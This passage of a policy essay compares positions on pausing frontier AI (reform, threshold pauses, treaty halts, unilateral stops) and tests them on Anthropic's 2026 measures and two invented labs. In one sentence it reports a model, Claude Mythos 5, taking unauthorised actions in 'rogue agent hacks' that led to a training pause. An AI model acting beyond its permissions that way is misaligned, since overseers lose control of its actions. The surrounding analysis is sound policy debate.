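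| What should a lab do meanwhile? | The 2026 summary makes no separate demand | The 2025 proposal makes no demand to stop alone | Admit evaluators and delay using new models for research | Work on safety and help build the means to stop | Move staff to alignment and products |

### If governments refuse

These groups sound most alike when they describe the agreement they hope for. Their advice differs more if the governments say no.

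MIRI would build the capacity to halt frontier AI development and keep pursuing a treaty. It has little interest in helping American companies stay ahead during the talks, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, argued that racing ahead of China would gain only a couple of months for safety work.

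Lifland would take those months if the talks failed. MIRI regards an American race to superintelligence as unacceptably dangerous, so the two could campaign together for the same treaty but disagree about what to do if it failed.

Alexander also most wants a global pause, with spending the lead as his fallback. He criticizes only unilateral stopping. Mowshowitz defends the activists who demand a treaty. He had already argued in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, after the Hugging Face break-in, that many people were right to have become far more alarmed.

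Irving would not leave the next move to governments at all, since a lab can begin a trial stop without them.

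## Which differences matter when judging a lab

People who disagree about what governments should do often have to judge the same lab. A researcher has to decide whether to accept a job at Anthropic, and a senator whether to trust its advice, long before anyone knows if there will be a treaty. Only some of the six questions that separate the positions affect how people judge a lab. A question does if two people who disagree on it, but agree on the other five, would rate a lab differently.

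Who enforces a halt would rarely affect the judgment of a lab. MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto each, while PauseAI wants no single country to have one, but nothing OpenAI did in 2026 looks better under one scheme than under the other. How a halt ends also matters little, because a treaty that expires after five years and one with no end date would stop the same training runs on the first day. These disputes affect the judgment mainly when a lab takes part in them, for example by lobbying against inspections.

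What has to stop matters more, because it determines what counts as restraint. If all capabilities research ought to stop, a lab that postpones one training run and continues everything else has done little of what is required. What should trigger the halt also matters, because it determines whether a lab that is still training should already have stopped. But the verdict depends most on whether a lab ought to stop even if its rivals don't. If it should, every frontier lab fails, and good conduct can only make the failure less serious. If a lab ought to stop only when others do, it can pass while training its next model, and critics have to judge it by what it does until then.

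### Three judgements about a lab

Someone who defends a lab may mean that it is more careful than its rivals, that its existence lowers the total risk from AI, or that building frontier AI is permissible at all. The most careful lab in the industry can still raise the total risk, and a lab can lower the total risk by doing something that nobody should do.

Suppose two careless labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. A third, much more careful lab joins them, and the risk from its own models is only 4%. But it competes so well that the other two hurry, and the risk from each rises to 12%. The combined risk is now about 26%, so the new lab has made the world more dangerous even though its own risk is a third of either rival's. To bring the combined risk back to 19%, its example would have to reduce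 each rival's risk to about 8%. Even then the lab itself would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and someone who refuses such work on moral grounds would not accept that making competitors safer justifies that risk.

Amodei's defense of the race to the top is a claim about total risk. Evidence that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI can't establish that claim, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without Anthropic.

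A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% when another lab does. That is right if somebody is certain to build it quickly, but the figures don't show whether Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry. A 20% chance of disaster is also an extraordinary risk to impose on strangers, even if the alternative is 40%.

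*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is second-hand opinion, and someone who holds it could still think Anthropic is the most careful lab. The company with the most capable models will probably reach dangerous abilities first, so it could be the most likely source of a catastrophe even if it takes more care than any other company.

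*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It says that Anthropic races to build self-improving AI like the other labs while using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It does not claim that any rival is safer. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They include Soares of MIRI, Elmore of PauseAI US and Irving, but also Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for urging faster AI development. People can evidently agree that a lab is unsafe while disagreeing about what to do about it.

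### Four verdicts on Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November gave critics specific measures to judge. Besides the six-week delay to pretraining and the 14-day waiting period, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

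A practice reformer would probably welcome all this, and might value the staff transfers more than the delay, because reformers think the danger depends on how carefully a lab builds. The hundred people transferred are only about 2% of a workforce of more than 5,000, but they know how the models are made and will be working on security and alignment before the next model exists. The reformer would still want to know whether the work succeeded. Embedded evaluators could help by comparing the company's security and training methods in November with those in January.

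Supporters of threshold pauses would be less satisfied, because they consider a pause reliable only if a stated danger triggers it. Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. A threshold pause is supposed to set such a condition before training, but the passage announcing the delay includes neither a dangerous ability nor a test that the company must pass before it goes ahead. In February, Anthropic had already withdrawn its general promise to stop, so its rivals can't predict when it will next hold back.

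This critic would like Amodei's proposals for a law better. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his call to block models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a law would apply to Anthropic even when holding back was very inconvenient.

Supporters of a treaty halt start from the premise that no American lab can make superintelligence safe in the time its lead allows. Lifland called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He mainly objects that it has little about international coordination and rejects a pause. A treaty supporter could reasonably think that the harm from this rejection outweighs the benefit of the six weeks, since governments are less likely to negotiate a halt if the head of a leading lab calls it infeasible.

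The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gave a much harsher verdict. He supports SURA, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström imagined the driver slowing from 90 km/h to 50. When he read about the 14-day wait, he revised the slower speed to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop, because he believes anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do.

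Häggström's assumptions are favorable to Anthropic. He supposes that the company will build six more generations of Claude before it loses control, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each one, which gives a total delay of 84 days. The AI Futures Project assumes other research continues during the wait, and expects a delay of about two to four weeks.

Stopping a car makes its passengers safe, but if Anthropic stops, everybody still faces the risk from OpenAI and other labs. Under Häggström's principle, Anthropic should clearly stop if that would delay a catastrophe. It is much less clear what the principle requires if a more careless lab would then take the lead and cause the catastrophe sooner. Amodei would also deny that Anthropic is on course to destroy the world, so he could accept the principle and keep developing AI.

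### Lab X and Lab Y

Real labs do many things at once, so it can be hard to tell which of their activities a critic objects to. Two invented labs make this clearer.

Lab X publishes honest risk reports, gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, protects its weights well and fixes problems before release. It also lobbies against giving governments any power to stop frontier training, including through a treaty. Lab Y tests its models less thoroughly and has had several embarrassing accidents. But it has promised to stop frontier training if four named rivals stop on the same date, it lets inspectors see how it uses its chips, and its executives ask for a treaty whenever they testify to Congress.

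| Position | Preferred lab | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practice reform | X | Careful development reduces the danger now |
| Threshold pause | Y, if its tests are good enough | Every developer needs a rule that can stop it, and X opposes one |
| Spending the lead | X, unless a treaty looks likely | If the race continues, the most careful lab should be in front |
| Treaty halt | Y | No lab's practices are good enough for superintelligence |
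| Unilateral stop | Neither, though Y is less bad | Both are still building, but Y would stop under some conditions |

Reformers might disagree about Lab X. Some trust the race to the top and would expect other companies to copy its methods. Others want the methods to be compulsory and would have to worry about its lobbying, because a lab with an excellent record is well placed to persuade lawmakers that nobody needs the power to stop it. If lawmakers agreed, careless labs would benefit as much as Lab X.

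Supporters of threshold pauses face a different difficulty. Lab Y would accept a rule requiring it to stop, but its tests are poor, so it might not notice that the rule applied. Lab X would notice and might well stop voluntarily, but nobody could force it to.

A treaty supporter should also hesitate before choosing Lab Y. If its rivals never stop, its promise achieves little and people are still exposed to its carelessly built models. One of those models could cause a fatal accident before negotiations began. Lab Y is the better choice only if its support makes a treaty noticeably more likely. Its pledge does avoid some of the ambiguity that Irving sees in conditional promises, because it specifies the rivals and the date, and outsiders can check whether Lab Y itself has stopped.

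Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI closely matches either invented lab. Anthropic has some of Lab X's good practices, but it asks for government power to block training, which Lab X opposes. A day before Anthropic's June 2026 call for a way to slow or pause AI development, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must decide the rules, not private companies acting alone, according to The Inquirer (2026). Either invented lab could make the same argument, but Lab Y would be asking for a treaty, while Lab X could make it confidently expecting governments to do nothing.

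### What would earn a critic's endorsement

*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* lists what a lab would have to do to win one critic's support. The critic finds the arguments for catastrophic misalignment largely convincing, but doubts that they are strong enough evidence to persuade the world to adopt a moratorium. Better evidence would require experiments in which researchers repeat parts of a model's training with small changes and see how its behaviour differs. In the essay's deliberately trivial example, most models answer "octopus" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, and researchers should be able to find out which stage of training causes this. If such work requires frontier models, a frontier lab might be worth having.

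The essay's main condition is that the lab seriously prepare to pause. Its executives would say in most interviews, and in nearly all testimony, that nobody confidently knows how to build superintelligence safely and that every company may have to stop. They would try to get other labs to sign a similar statement. New employees would learn in their first days that the company expects to pause at some point, and that their shares could then lose much of their value. Board members who understand the technology and own no shares would decide when to pause. The lab would also need a record of honesty, careful releases, good judgement and very strong security.

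The writer does not ask labs to pledge to stop immediately if all the other leading labs agree to stop. The writer argues that the best point to stop is a matter of judgement, because researchers can still learn from stronger models. A lab that constantly told the public it would probably have to pause might do about as much to bring other labs along as it would by making the pledge. This critic could therefore endorse a lab that Stop The AI Race would still protest against.

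Commenters disagreed about what the lab should do once it had paused. One wanted it to use more than half its computing power for safety work and move more than half its capabilities researchers there. Another thought a company built for rapid growth was a bad place for safety research, because its staff would be attached to building powerful systems and could become very rich by resuming development.

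Another commenter guessed that the existing labs would fail every condition, though Anthropic might get partial credit on a few. Anthropic's public statements fit that guess. Nolan notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is more than most companies would tell investors. But its chief executive tells the public that a pause is undesirable, while the essay calls for executives to prepare people for one.

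### Tests that most positions can share

Supporters of reform, thresholds and treaties could put five questions to any lab without first settling their own disagreements:

- Can outsiders check whether it keeps its commitments?
- Do the commitments hold when keeping them is expensive?
- What does it ask lawmakers to do?
- Does it speed up the whole field?
- Has it said what would make it stop?

The six-week delay shows why outside checks matter. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing, someone inside would expose it. Whistleblowers offer some protection, but they take large personal risks and may not come forward. METR's team inside Anthropic could settle the question more reliably by comparing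 the company's training schedule from before the announcement with what it did afterwards.

Investors didn't seem to regard the delay as expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company was worth around $1 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $70 billion. The rise may have had other causes, such as rumours over the weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic may also have fallen behind its competitors in ways investors haven't noticed. Even so, the announcement is poor evidence that the company would hold back if its shareholders objected.

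Anthropic's earlier pause is somewhat better evidence. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. If the two overlapped, Anthropic probably lost less ground to its main rival than it would have by stopping alone. Neither company has publicly faced the hardest case, which would be stopping while a competitor was about to overtake it.

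It also matters who would make the decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can still delay or stop a release now that the company is public. But in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, Tangermann (2026) reports that a former employee doubts the trust has any meaningful power, and that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. Outsiders will learn more from the first time the trust overrules the executives on an important model than from its formal powers.

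Anthropic's lobbying is fairly good even by the standards of people who think its safety work is inadequate. In his November essay, Amodei opposed any broad federal ban on state AI laws and wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, but *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Support for a rule is less likely to be self-serving if the rule would restrict the lab itself when it most wanted to go ahead, as a government power to block training would. Export controls on chips, which Amodei also supports, may be good policy, but they mostly restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them is not much of a sacrifice.

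Whether a lab speeds up the field is harder to check, since critics would need to know how fast its rivals would have moved without it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Critics can also ask how much of a lab's safety research needs the newest models. A footnote in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* suggests a company that would train and study only models at the level of GPT-4, for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year instead of billions. Its tentative guess is that researchers could learn most of what they need to about how training shapes behaviour from such models. Amodei, who has a low opinion of research on the models of 2023, would disagree, but critics could ask him to name the experiments that only a frontier lab can do.

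Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. But he doesn't say in that passage what evidence would convince him, and the people who would have to change their minds own large stakes in the company. A more informative answer would name a finding, such as that the lab's best models can do most of its research and its own staff still can't tell whether the models are hiding their goals. A supporter of threshold pauses would want that answer to be binding. The endorsement essay would accept public statements that the lab could revise, as long as it kept making them. On both views, either would be better than a promise that depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

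### Where the tests run out

Two people can agree on how a lab does on all five tests and still disagree about whether to support it, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. The choice between Lab X and Lab Y shows how large this effect can be. Suppose only one of them can lead the industry, humanity has a 95% chance of survival if governments agree on a halt, and Lab X's lobbying keeps the chance of a halt at 5%. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

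| Difficulty of alignment | Survival without a halt if X leads | Survival without a halt if Y leads | Chance of a halt needed to prefer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 94% | No chance is high enough |
| Hard | 70% | 60% | Over 32% |
| Nearly hopeless | 10% | 8% | Over 7% |

In the middle case, the chance of survival with Lab X is 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 70%, or about 71%. Lab Y does better only if its support raises the chance of a halt from 5% to more than 32%, which is a lot to expect of one company. If alignment is nearly hopeless, raising the chance of a halt to a little over 7% is enough. If alignment is easy, building with Lab X is slightly safer than a halt, so Lab Y's support for a treaty has no value.

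The five tests can't show which position in the table is right. A lab might keep every promise and lobby for the right laws, and still no one would know whether its methods will work on a superintelligence. So a reformer and a supporter of a treaty halt can both believe everything in an honest risk report and still disagree about whether the lab should train its next model.

The table doesn't show whether it is acceptable for either lab to build at all. Even if alignment is easy, Lab X leaves a 3% chance that humanity does not survive, or 240 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Someone who thinks no company may take such a risk with strangers' lives will reject both labs in every row.
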